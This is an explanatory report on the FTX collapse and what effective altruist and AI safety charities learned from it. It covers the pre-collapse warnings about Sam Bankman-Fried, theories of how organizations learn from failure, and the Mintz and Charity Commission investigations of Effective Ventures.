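# What effective altruist and AI safety organizations learned from the collapse of FTX

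## Effective altruism, FTX and how organizations learn from failure

FTX was a company through which customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. It went bankrupt in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, spent billions of dollars of customers' money. He was also one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and to AI safety, research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. Charities in both fields lost grants they had counted on, and some faced demands to return money they had received. The charities also had to work out how they had come to rely on a man who was running a fraud, and what to do differently.

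### The ideas and the donors

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a network of organizations that try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Much of its moral starting point comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in a 1972 essay that someone who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child has the same duty towards a child dying of poverty far away. The movement added that some charities save many more lives per dollar than others, so a donor who cares equally about everyone affected should find those charities and give to them, even if another cause has more personal appeal. The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, at Oxford in 2009, and the name "effective altruism" followed two years later. The movement has no governing body, so a failure by "EA" is always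 a failure by particular people and organizations, each of whom can think that explaining it is someone else's job.

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the pay. A banker who gives away half of a large salary can fund several charity workers. If the same person joined a charity instead, they would mostly displace another applicant who would have done the job nearly as well. Bankman-Fried became the best-known example of earning to give. According to a profile by the venture capital firm Sequoia, quoted by a commenter beneath MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), MacAskill made this argument to the young Bankman-Fried, who replied, "Yep. That makes sense." He went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and later started his own. Earning to give can also encourage dangerous risk-taking. A second billion dollars is worth much less than the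 first to someone who spends it on himself, but a donor with a long list of good causes may value the two almost equally, and will then accept gambles that a selfish owner would refuse. That reasoning applies to the donor's own money and does not justify risking customers' deposits. MacAskill wrote that anyone who had committed fraud at FTX had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement.

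Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as people alive now and may vastly outnumber them, and that what people do today could affect how future people live or whether they exist. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI not aligned with human aims at one in ten. By this reasoning, multiplying even a tiny reduction in such a risk by the number of possible future lives gives a larger expected benefit than almost anything else a donor could fund. Critics dispute every factor in that calculation, above all whether anybody can tell which actions reduce the risk, but a few very rich people found it convincing.

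AI safety came to depend on those few people because hardly anyone else was paying for it. The work produces research papers, tests and trained staff, which consumers don't buy, and most of the hoped-for benefit goes to strangers and to people not yet born. In 2022 governments had barely started to spend on it, and AI companies paid mainly for their own teams. Independent groups relied on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and on a few others, such as the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. When Bankman-Fried began giving on a large scale, the field gained a second dominant funder and seemed less dependent on a single source, but the new money came through the same small circle. Nick Beckstead, who ran Bankman-Fried's foundation, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

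### Who was who in November 2022

Even people who worked for the organizations find their names confusing, partly because the umbrella charity now called Effective Ventures used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one of its projects still has that name.

| Organization | What it was | Connection with Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| FTX | A cryptocurrency exchange with headquarters in the Bahamas | Co-founder and chief executive |
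| Alameda Research | A firm that traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit | Co-founder and majority owner |
| FTX Foundation | The charitable arm of FTX | He and his colleagues paid for it |
| FTX Future Fund | The Foundation's grantmaking arm for long-term risks, including AI, launched in February 2022 | His fortune was to supply most of the grants |
| Effective Ventures (EV) | Two linked charities, EV UK and EV US, that legally housed about a dozen projects | Received FTX money |
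| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | A project within EV that runs the movement's conferences and online forum | Employed him briefly before he started Alameda |
| 80,000 Hours | A project within EV that gives career advice | Promoted him as an example of earning to give |
| Open Philanthropy | The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025 | A separate donor with separate money |

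EV was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status, bank accounts and staff to projects that are not themselves charities. Sponsorship spares a new project months of paperwork, but it also exposes projects to each other's legal risks, because one legal body holds all their money. A creditor's claim over a grant to one project could therefore harm another, such as a career-advice service. Several of EV's projects worked directly on AI safety, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people entering the field. EV's management had not kept up as it took on more projects.

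Two trustees of EV also held positions in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and Will MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Prosecutors accused neither of taking part in the fraud, but their dual roles created a conflict of interest. Trustees owe their loyalty to the charity and must judge whether it can safely accept a donor's money and build plans on it. Before FTX failed, the dual roles gave EV trustees who understood its biggest new source of funds. After the failure, the conflict kept the trustees who knew the donor best out of the board's decisions about him.

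### The collapse and the criminal case

Alameda held an account on FTX like other customers, but FTX's software let Alameda's balance fall far below zero. Gary Wang, FTX's other co-founder, testified at the trial that the limit on this negative balance eventually reached about $65 billion. Alameda could therefore withdraw money that other customers had deposited. Some deposits went directly to Alameda, because FTX at first had no bank account of its own and told customers to wire their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled.

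On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of the firm's apparent wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created, so Alameda's solvency depended on confidence in FTX. The article set off a run by customers that exposed an $8 billion gap in the exchange's accounts, according to Zimmerman, in *Sam Bankman-Fried Formally Seeks Presidential Pardon From Trump, Files Clemency Petition*. FTX stopped paying out on 8 November. Binance, a larger exchange, agreed to buy FTX that day but pulled out the next.

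The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, writing that the fund probably could not honor many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive. MacAskill had resigned from the advisory post in a short email. In the public statement that followed, he judged it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to rescue Alameda, and offered to apologize if new information cleared them.

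Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, and Wang pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud, embezzlement and conspiracy (The Straits Times, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026).

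Bankman-Fried has spent 2026 trying to undo his conviction. In April, Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had written himself, and refused to let him withdraw it (Bloomberg, *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026). In June, the Justice Department listed his application for a presidential pardon as pending. The White House had said in February that President Trump would not grant one (Schwartz, *Sam Bankman-Fried is waging a social media campaign for a pardon*, 2026), and a spokesperson told Grigera Naón (2026) after the filing that the odds remained slight. On 12 June, in the same week as the application, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and called the government's evidence "robust". Bankman-Fried then asked the US Supreme Court to review both the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks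 Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

In his appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that everyone would have got their money back in time. The factual claim has some basis. FTX had bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic that later became very valuable, and Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, notes that it substantially helped to repay customers. The appeals court held that this was no defense because customers were defrauded as soon as their money moved to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money," as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). For the charities, the same reasoning implies that later repayments cannot settle whether the money FTX gave away in 2022 was clean at the time.

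### How organizations learn, and how they avoid it

Management scholars have studied for half a century why some organizations change after a failure and others repeat it. Chris Argyris of Harvard and Donald Schön of MIT supplied much of the vocabulary in *Organizational Learning* (1978). They defined an error as a mismatch between what people intended and what happened, and learning as finding and correcting it. Individuals find the mismatch, but the organization has learned only when the discovery becomes part of something that outlasts them, such as its rules, its training or its shared understanding of how to do the work. For example, a nurse who notices that two drugs come in nearly identical bottles will be careful from then on, but the hospital has learned only once it makes a lasting change, such as storing the bottles apart.

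Argyris and Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an error within their existing goals and assumptions, from double-loop learning, in which they revise the goals and assumptions themselves. Argyris often illustrated the difference with a thermostat. If it is set to 68 degrees, it turns the heating on whenever the room gets colder than that, which is single-loop learning. Asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting, or whether the room needs heating at all, is double-loop learning.

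Double-loop learning is not always better, because sometimes an organization's assumptions are sound and only its procedures are faulty. A charity that never checked its donors may only need a procedure for checking them, and a year of debate about its founding principles could leave that gap open. The charity should reexamine its assumptions if the error would recur even with the new procedure in place.

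Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for habits that spare people embarrassment or threat and, in doing so, keep them from discussing the cause. In a 1977 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, he described a large corporation that abandoned a failing product after losing more than $100 million on it. At least five employees had known six years earlier that the product was a failure and had written memos saying so. But managers above them, who had promised good results to their own superiors, softened the bad news before passing it up. No one needed to order a cover-up, and everyone avoided mentioning what was happening. Argyris thought this silence did the most damage, because people cannot fix a habit they refuse to acknowledge.

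The evidence for this theory is limited because Argyris and Schön worked mostly from case studies and records of managers' conversations, often gathered while advising the companies, and seldom had a comparison group. The theory is also hard to refute if every silence counts as a defensive routine. People keep quiet for other reasons, such as a lawyer's instructions or a promise of confidentiality, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

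Another difficulty is that organizations have only one disaster to learn from. "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer" (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations draw lessons from very few events. With a single case, almost any feature of the situation can look like the cause. March and Barbara Levitt had earlier described "superstitious learning", in which people feel sure they have learned something but have misread the link between what they did and what followed. If a charity adopts ten reforms after one fraud and then suffers no fraud for four years, it has little idea which reforms mattered, or whether any did.

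### The blameless postmortem

Aviation has done more than most fields to make it easier to talk about failure. The international rules for accident investigation, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, make prevention the sole objective and state that the purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. An investigator who concludes only that the pilot made a mistake has found nothing else to fix, and a pilot who expects punishment will say as little as possible. Investigators therefore ask why the mistake seemed reasonable at the time and what would stop the next competent person from making it. Software engineers took much of this approach from air-safety practice and popularized the phrase "blameless postmortem", which means a written account of how a failure happened and what should change that looks for causes in systems and does not assign guilt.

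A 1974 plane crash shows the danger of organizations not sharing warnings. On 1 December, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was too low for the terrain. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same kind of clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The near miss led to a national system for confidential reports, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover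 crimes.

That exclusion means the method does not cover Bankman-Fried's conduct, but it does cover the conduct of the charities, whose staff mostly made decisions that seemed sensible to them. But the aviation system works under conditions that a charity cannot create for itself. In the United States, a public agency that can demand records writes the report, publishes it and addresses recommendations to named bodies. Federal law bars the use of that report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A charity has no such protection if it writes candidly about its mistakes while a bankruptcy estate decides whom to sue.

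Three questions help in judging how an organization responded to FTX. The first is whether somebody with access to the records found out what people knew and decided, or merely ruled out the worst. The second is who could see the findings, since United's knowledge did not help TWA's passengers. The third is what changed in practice, and whether the organization made the change because of FTX or had already planned it.

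It is hard to tell whether the change would have helped. Readers of *A personal statement on FTX* began arguing about this almost immediately. One asked what checks MacAskill had made before agreeing to advise the Future Fund. Another objected that traders and investors, with far more money at stake and far more information, had also missed the fraud. A third answered that people in the movement had known Bankman-Fried's character and his colleagues in a way that outside investors had not. Both replies can be right, but they suggest different remedies. A charity reviewing FTX's finances would probably have found nothing that professional investors had missed, but it might have learned a lot by calling a few of the people who had left Alameda after a dispute in 2018.

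## Warnings about Bankman-Fried before the collapse

Some leaders of EA organizations heard from people who had left Alameda, but they dispute press reports about what they were told and when. If nobody had told the charities anything, they needed better ways of finding out about their donors, but if they were told and carried on regardless, their mistake was in how they weighed the information, and more of it would have helped little.

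### Donor, employee and trustee

Bankman-Fried was an important donor to the movement before he owned a company. According to *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2024), the website of 80,000 Hours listed him as having given between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017. The organization had raised only about £1 million by the end of 2016, so roughly a tenth of that, and possibly much more, came from Bankman-Fried, then a young trader at Jane Street. Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* describes him as one of CEA's biggest donors as well.

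After leaving Jane Street, Bankman-Fried worked at CEA for about two months as director of development. He also sat on the board of CEA's American charity until 2019. AnonymousEAForumAccount complains that no EA leader or organization set out these facts together after FTX failed. They think the omission hides a likely source of bias, since most people are lenient toward someone who has funded much of their budget.

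Bankman-Fried started Alameda in late 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, and they planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to EA causes, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023. Nearly all the early staff were also effective altruists. When they fell out with Bankman-Fried, they often complained to people who were friends or former colleagues of both sides.

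### The split at Alameda in 2018

Within months Alameda was losing money, and its managers could not say how much it had left. "We didn't have a clear accounting record of all the trades we'd done," Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer there, told TIME. In early April 2018 four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and threatened to quit if he stayed. He refused the next day. The management team resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left as well.

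TIME reviewed a planning document that the executives had prepared for that meeting. In it they accused Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence", "misreporting numbers" and "failing to update investors on poor performance". They did not trust him to meet investors alone and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They also believed he had broken an agreement that would have left him with 40% of the firm. Two people told the magazine that he had registered himself as the sole owner.

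Ben West, who quit Alameda after about three months, judged Bankman-Fried less harshly in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, published soon after the magazine's report. West thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings, and recalled that Alameda earned less than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. But Bankman-Fried did not mind West telling job candidates to stay away, and Alameda paid West for a share of the company that the two had agreed on only informally. West was also fairly confident that the dispute over ownership was more complicated than the magazine implied, but agreed with Bouscal about the firm's accounts.

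The two sides of this argument often describe the split differently. MacAskill calls it a "management dispute". A commenter beneath MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) objected that it was an ethical dispute over whether to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. West went back to the agenda for the buyout meeting and found no mention of the missing money, but did not think "benign management dispute" was right either. The planning document supports West on this, because misreporting numbers to the people whose money is at risk is dishonest, whereas poor accounting alone would be a management failing.

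### What reached the movement's leaders

TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. Its report drew on documents and interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous. It said at least three people had personally warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. In one email its reporters saw, someone wrote that they had raised doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, and that he had dismissed the doubts as "rumor".

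MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions, citing the investigation that EV had commissioned, and Karnofsky did not reply. In remarks that AnonymousEAForumAccount quotes, Karnofsky has since said that he heard from some of the people who left and could imagine "low-integrity behavior" from Bankman-Fried. He said he knew of nothing that made him expect what happened or put him in a position to denounce anyone. *Holden Karnofsky’s recent comments on FTX*, a forum post that collects his views, reports that he regrets setting aside some concerns because he thought the situation was not his responsibility.

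MacAskill gave his own account in April 2024, 13 months after the magazine's report. He spoke to Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, and wrote *Personal reflections on FTX* to accompany it. His account differs from the magazine's on four points.

| Point | What TIME reported | What MacAskill says |
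|---|---|---|
| When he heard | Mac Aulay and others warned him, Beckstead and Karnofsky in the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation and in the months after it | He heard about the dispute only afterwards |
| What he heard | That Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had schemed to control the whole company and behaved unethically | That Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept lower returns |
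| Relationships with subordinates | People told him repeatedly that these were inappropriate | In mid-2022 he heard of one relationship, with someone who was "not even really an employee", and did not hear that it was bad |
| A tense conversation with Mac Aulay | Bouscal, a close friend of hers, says he took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" her | He remembers a heated talk about a different issue, and says she does not think he meant to intimidate her |

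The accounts of the relationships cannot both be right. The accounts of timing may conflict less than they seem to, because the magazine described several people warning three leaders over many months, which could be accurate even if nobody spoke to MacAskill before April. What MacAskill heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty matters most, and he has not contradicted the report on that point. As of July 2024, AnonymousEAForumAccount knew of no statement in which MacAskill denied hearing ethical complaints. MacAskill had described only complaints about competence and risk, which would be misleading if he had also heard ethical ones.

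Neither version is easy to check. The magazine did not publish the emails, and some of its sources had fallen out bitterly with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill was recalling conversations from about six years earlier, with his own reputation at stake. He asked several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment to read the main part of his account, and they told him it was accurate, but they could confirm only what they had said to him themselves, not what Mac Aulay had said. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA, which might explain why they gave her warnings less weight. The same person thought MacAskill and Beckstead nevertheless had "significant amounts of evidence" against Bankman-Fried's character.

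### The seat on CEA's board

Bankman-Fried remained a trustee of CEA's American charity for about a year after the split. In November 2022, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported that CEA's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and taken no action. TIME later reported that MacAskill had helped conduct an internal CEA investigation relating to Alameda in 2019. Semafor relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the trustees' discussions, and TIME relied on one unnamed participant in the investigation. The two reports may describe the same event, with one of the dates wrong. CEA declined to comment to Semafor and did not explain to TIME why Bankman-Fried left the board.

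MacAskill explains Bankman-Fried's departure from CEA's board in a footnote to *Personal reflections on FTX*, without mentioning an inquiry. After the dispute, MacAskill asked an investor in Alameda whether Bankman-Fried should leave the board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee suggested that Bankman-Fried step down, arguing that he brought no unique skills or experience to the board, that he did not add to its diversity, and that CEA now employed people from Alameda who were unhappy with him. Bankman-Fried was also becoming busier. In mid-2019 CEA began to reform its board, and he agreed to leave.

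MacAskill considered this investor the most reliable source on the dispute and thought they largely sided with those who had left. But the investor was an odd person to ask about a charity's trustee, because a charity needs to know whether its trustee tells the truth about money. Someone who has invested in a trading firm wants to know whether it will make a profit, and may tolerate a difficult founder who seems likely to deliver one.

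### Why the complaints lost their force

The people who left in 2018 expected Alameda to fail. By the end of 2021, FTX was worth $40 billion on paper and had backing from well-known investment firms. MacAskill concluded that the early complaints had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured, and he says several of those who left thought so too. Some of those who left traded on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there. Others took grants from the Future Fund or advised it. MacAskill quotes one former employee, who said in March 2023 of the time before the collapse, "I had just conceded epistemic defeat on this issue".

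The profits were evidence against the prediction that Alameda would collapse, but they were weak evidence about whether its founder lied, because a trader who misleads his investors can do very well while prices are rising. Another objection, from a commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX*, was that people with old grievances may have returned to Bankman-Fried's circle without trusting him. By 2022 he was paying for a large part of the movement's growth, so they had a strong reason to stay on good terms with him. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement had discouraged people from speaking against him, especially if they hoped to work for an EA organization.

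Another commenter on MacAskill's post had worried throughout 2021 that FTX was taking reckless risks and buying large amounts of its own tokens to support their price. The commenter described these worries to one person in the movement, who was not alarmed and later could not remember most of them. The commenter also tried to discuss them with other people but failed because they were busy, uninterested or afraid of sharing sensitive information.

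The last known warning came in July 2022, four months before the bankruptcy. The New Yorker, as quoted by AnonymousEAForumAccount, reported that a member of a private Slack group for EA leaders passed on word that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The sender added that Bankman-Fried's reputation was "very bad" in some circles, was closely tied to EA and might get "much, much worse". Another participant said the message got "surprisingly little engagement", mostly people thanking the sender. MacAskill told the magazine's reporter that he did not recall seeing it. AnonymousEAForumAccount found that two years later no EA leader had publicly acknowledged the message except to deny having seen it, and nobody had disputed that it existed.

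This is the only reported warning that mentioned a crime. But the sender said they had no data on how Bankman-Fried's reputation might worsen, and called the matter "a major PR vulnerability". A reader would take that as a publicity problem. The warning did not prompt anyone to ask whether the charities could count on FTX's money, or whether it belonged to someone else.

### Knowing, foreseeing and doubting

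There is no evidence that leaders of EA organizations knew about the fraud. None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime, and the law firm Mintz, which EV hired to investigate, found no sign that anyone at EV had known of one. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, so the people who quit Alameda in April 2018 could not have known about it. Even AnonymousEAForumAccount, one of the leaders' more persistent critics, thinks it "incredibly unlikely" that any of them knew.

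The charge that they should have foreseen the collapse is also weak. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%. Lewis, who spent months with Bankman-Fried while writing *Going Infinite*, reported no signs of fraud, and FTX employees outside the inner circle left large sums on the exchange. MacAskill looked back for clues he might have missed and found little. The oddest clue was the news in September 2022 that FTX was raising money in Saudi Arabia. He asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no, but later pleaded guilty to fraud.

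Professional investors also missed the fraud, but MacAskill now thinks that venture capitalists are poor at detecting it, partly because finding it is often not in their interest. West believes he could have done better on one point, because a startup that cannot keep track of its trades is more likely to become a large company with bad accounts. The commenter who worried about FTX's tokens put the annual risk of customers losing their funds at 10% in November 2021 and lowered it to 5% in March 2022. This person was worried about hacking or bad investments rather than fraud, and still lost some savings in the bankruptcy.

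Even a charity that suspected no crime had reason to worry about such a number if it was hiring staff and signing leases based on one donor's promises. At 10% a year, the chance of disaster within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. At 5% a year, it is about 14%.

People still dispute whether the leaders had enough reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's character and limit their ties to him. In the leaders' defense, founders often quarrel, the accusations came from one side of a messy fight, and many of the accusers later seemed to have changed their minds. But the complaints in the planning document were specific, and they had led several people respected in the movement to leave a company they believed in. The leaders also knew the people involved and could have asked to see the evidence. On the current record, the criticism that they had enough reason to act is largely right, though it applies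 more to CEA, where he was a trustee, than to Open Philanthropy, where he held no position.

### What a warning should have changed

Suppose that in the summer of 2018 a trusted former colleague tells a charity's leaders that a donor misreports numbers to his investors, and they cannot tell whether it is true. How sure they need to be depends on what they are deciding, because some mistakes would do much more harm than others.

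The board seat is the easiest case to judge. Trustees approve accounts and are responsible for other people's money, so this accusation bore directly on the job. Nobody has a right to be a trustee, and a donor can step down quietly without any finding against him. The CEA employee thought the board would have lost no unique skills or experience. Even a one-in-five chance that the complaint was true would have justified asking Bankman-Fried to step down until someone had investigated. CEA may have investigated, but it has never said what it found.

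Promoting Bankman-Fried needed more care, because praise from a trusted person reaches people who have not heard the complaints. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked by text message. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, according to messages released in a lawsuit and quoted by TIME. MacAskill has since said that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as an investment that could produce more money to give away, and that he only wanted the two men to talk. He could have introduced them without vouching for Bankman-Fried. He did show some caution elsewhere, pushing for the Future Fund to have its own name because he thought it unwise to tie a foundation to a cryptocurrency company. But he also praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, and says he now hates that he helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

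The hardest question is whether charities should have taken Bankman-Fried's money. A charity can do a lot of good with a gift from an unpleasant man, and it would soon run short of funds if it refused every donor whose former employees were angry with him. But an accusation of misreporting raises doubts about whether the money is the donor's to give and whether more will follow. The Future Fund gave out more than $160 million in under nine months, including about $33 million to organizations connected with MacAskill. Before making plans that depended on this money, the recipients could have asked FTX who sat on its board, who its chief financial officer was and how it kept customers' deposits separate from Alameda's money.

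An investigation of FTX might not have uncovered the fraud, because Bankman-Fried could have lied about the deposits as he lied to everyone else. But it would have had a good chance of finding that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. MacAskill writes that knowing this would have helped "a lot more" than collecting people's opinions of Bankman-Fried. A charity with this information could have accepted the gifts and spent them slowly, or kept a larger reserve. FTX's customers would still have lost their deposits, but fewer projects would have run out of money.

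Nobody was responsible for making these inquiries. One commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* had taken some concerns to CEA's community health team, which mainly handles conflicts between people, and found it short of resources. West would prefer checks that run by default, so that a charity does not depend on someone noticing a warning and becoming certain of it.

Before it received FTX's money, CEA had promised to vet its donors. US prosecutors had charged another donor, Ben Delo, over weak anti-money-laundering controls at BitMEX, the cryptocurrency exchange he co-founded. In February 2021 CEA announced that it was writing a policy for checking all its donors with the help of lawyers, and that it had hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. In 2024 AnonymousEAForumAccount was still asking whether EV had followed those rules when it accepted money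 from Bankman-Fried. Even if it had, a firm searching public records would probably not have learned about the 2018 complaints unless someone at the charity passed them on.

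## The investigations by Mintz and the Charity Commission

Two formal inquiries examined EV after the collapse. Either could have established whether the charity had vetted Bankman-Fried as CEA promised in 2021, but neither published an answer. Mintz, an American law firm, worked for EV and reported to it privately. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, could demand documents and published its findings, but it had authority over only one of EV's two charities.

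### What EV asked Mintz to do

EV hired Mintz shortly after FTX failed. Its leaders did not yet know what had happened inside FTX, who had taken part, or whether the bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, would sue them. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, later explained that people at EV had wanted an investigation for several reasons. Knowing the facts would help EV defend itself in court, and the Charity Commission views charities more favorably if they look for their own problems. EV also wanted to learn whether anyone there had been involved in wrongdoing at FTX, or had done anything else that should affect whether they held an influential position.

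These purposes often conflict. A lawyer preparing for a lawsuit wants to learn every damaging fact and keep it from the other side. Someone deciding who should lead a charity needs an assessment of conduct that may have been legal, and the staff and donors who must trust that leader will want to know the reasons. One investigation can serve both purposes, but while a lawsuit is possible, the lawyer's needs will usually determine what becomes public.

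Jason Halperin led the work. He had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years in the Southern District of New York, the office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of people who knew about EV's dealings with FTX and Alameda, and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. The team finished in September 2023, shortly before Bankman-Fried's trial began.

Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000, and EV's staff also spent a great deal of time on it. By contrast, a commenter who had worked on proposals for reforming EA organizations, replying to AnonymousEAForumAccount's post, doubted that any EA group outside FTX would have seen it as its job to spend even $60,000 on vetting the company before it failed.

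### The one published finding

Robinson announced the result in December 2023 in *EV updates*, a forum post that also covered EV's settlement with the estate and its plan to break itself up. Mintz had found no evidence that any of EV's employees, trustees or sponsored-project leaders knew of the fraud. A reader, Stephen Clare, asked whether the firm could confirm this independently. Halperin replied the next day that Robinson's statements about the results were "100% true and accurate". He added that Ellison, Wang and Singh had since testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud.

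That testimony is good corroboration because it came from people who had taken part in the fraud and had no obvious reason to protect EV. Halperin also wrote that the people he met from EV's projects had impressed his team with their "genuine commitment and dedication". Their sincerity is weak evidence of how EV had dealt with its donor, since sincere people can misjudge someone who shares their ideals.

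A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of innocence if it was likely to uncover any wrongdoing. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an outsider had put the chance that somebody at EV knew about the fraud at 2%, and thought that Mintz would have found a trace of it 70% of the time. After the search found nothing, the chance would fall to (0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98), or about 0.6%. The 70% may be too high, because a private law firm cannot force outsiders to talk or to hand over their phones. But few people who knew the movement had taken the suspicion seriously, and Clare wrote that the finding did not surprise him. The finding was more useful to strangers, some of whom did suspect the movement of having helped Bankman-Fried.

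### Why the report stayed private

Robinson gave two reasons for publishing nothing more. Further details could expose people who had spoken to Mintz in confidence and had not agreed to publication. Publishing them could also cause EV to lose its legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. Privilege is easy to lose by accident, because a client who reveals a favorable part of a lawyer's report may have to hand over other material on the same subject. An opponent could then use an honest account of EV's mistakes to build a case against it.

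The risk of a lawsuit had fallen by the time Robinson wrote, because EV had settled with the estate, its most likely opponent. But the Charity Commission's inquiry was still open, and someone else might still have sued. The Commission finished its inquiry in May 2024. That October, Robinson wrote that EV still had no plans to publish more, again citing legal risk and confidentiality. Confidentiality was probably the stronger reason by then. Removing names would have protected some interviewees, but few people had worked closely with Bankman-Fried, and readers of a detailed account would have guessed who those people were.

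In a 2024 forum discussion, one commenter suggested how EV could have committed itself to openness. It could have published a list of questions in advance and had Mintz answer each one on a scale from confidently ruled out to almost certain. The questions might have included whether anyone had been negligent in vetting Bankman-Fried, and whether anyone had tried to silence people with concerns about him. If EV had then withheld an answer, readers could have drawn their own conclusions. This would have made the investigation much more informative, but it would also have alarmed EV's lawyers, because an opponent in court could use a published finding of negligence against EV.

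The same commenter guessed that if Mintz had cleared EV of negligence, EV would have said so. The suspicion is reasonable, but EV's silence is weak evidence for it, because Mintz may never have addressed negligence, and a cautious lawyer might have advised EV to release only one sentence whatever the rest of the report contained.

The commenter was answering a participant who thought the investigation counted in EV's favor, because people with a lot to hide would have feared that someone who read a damning report would leak it. The commenter replied that perhaps 10 to 15 people at EV had seen the full report, nearly all of them insiders who were unlikely to leak it. The number was a guess, and EV has not said how many people read the report. The participant said the commenter's points made sense, and admitted not having thought of asking the investigator to answer specific questions in public.

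### How wide was the investigation?

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of EV US in 2023 over how EV's board and other leaders of the movement had acted before and after the crisis. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she called Mintz's investigation "narrow" and wrote that it mainly concerned EV's legal exposure. Rob Bensinger, who had been calling for a public inquiry, had described it similarly but partly corrected himself in a comment on her post. He still understood the main goal to be reducing EV's legal exposure, but thought Mintz had covered a somewhat wider range of topics to that end, possibly including conflict-of-interest policies. He said it was hard to be sure because EV had not shared the details.

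MacAskill's description on the Clearer Thinking podcast sounded broader. He said EV had commissioned an investigation into its relationships with FTX. AnonymousEAForumAccount objected that this would be misleading if Mintz had set out only to establish that nobody at EV knew of the crime.

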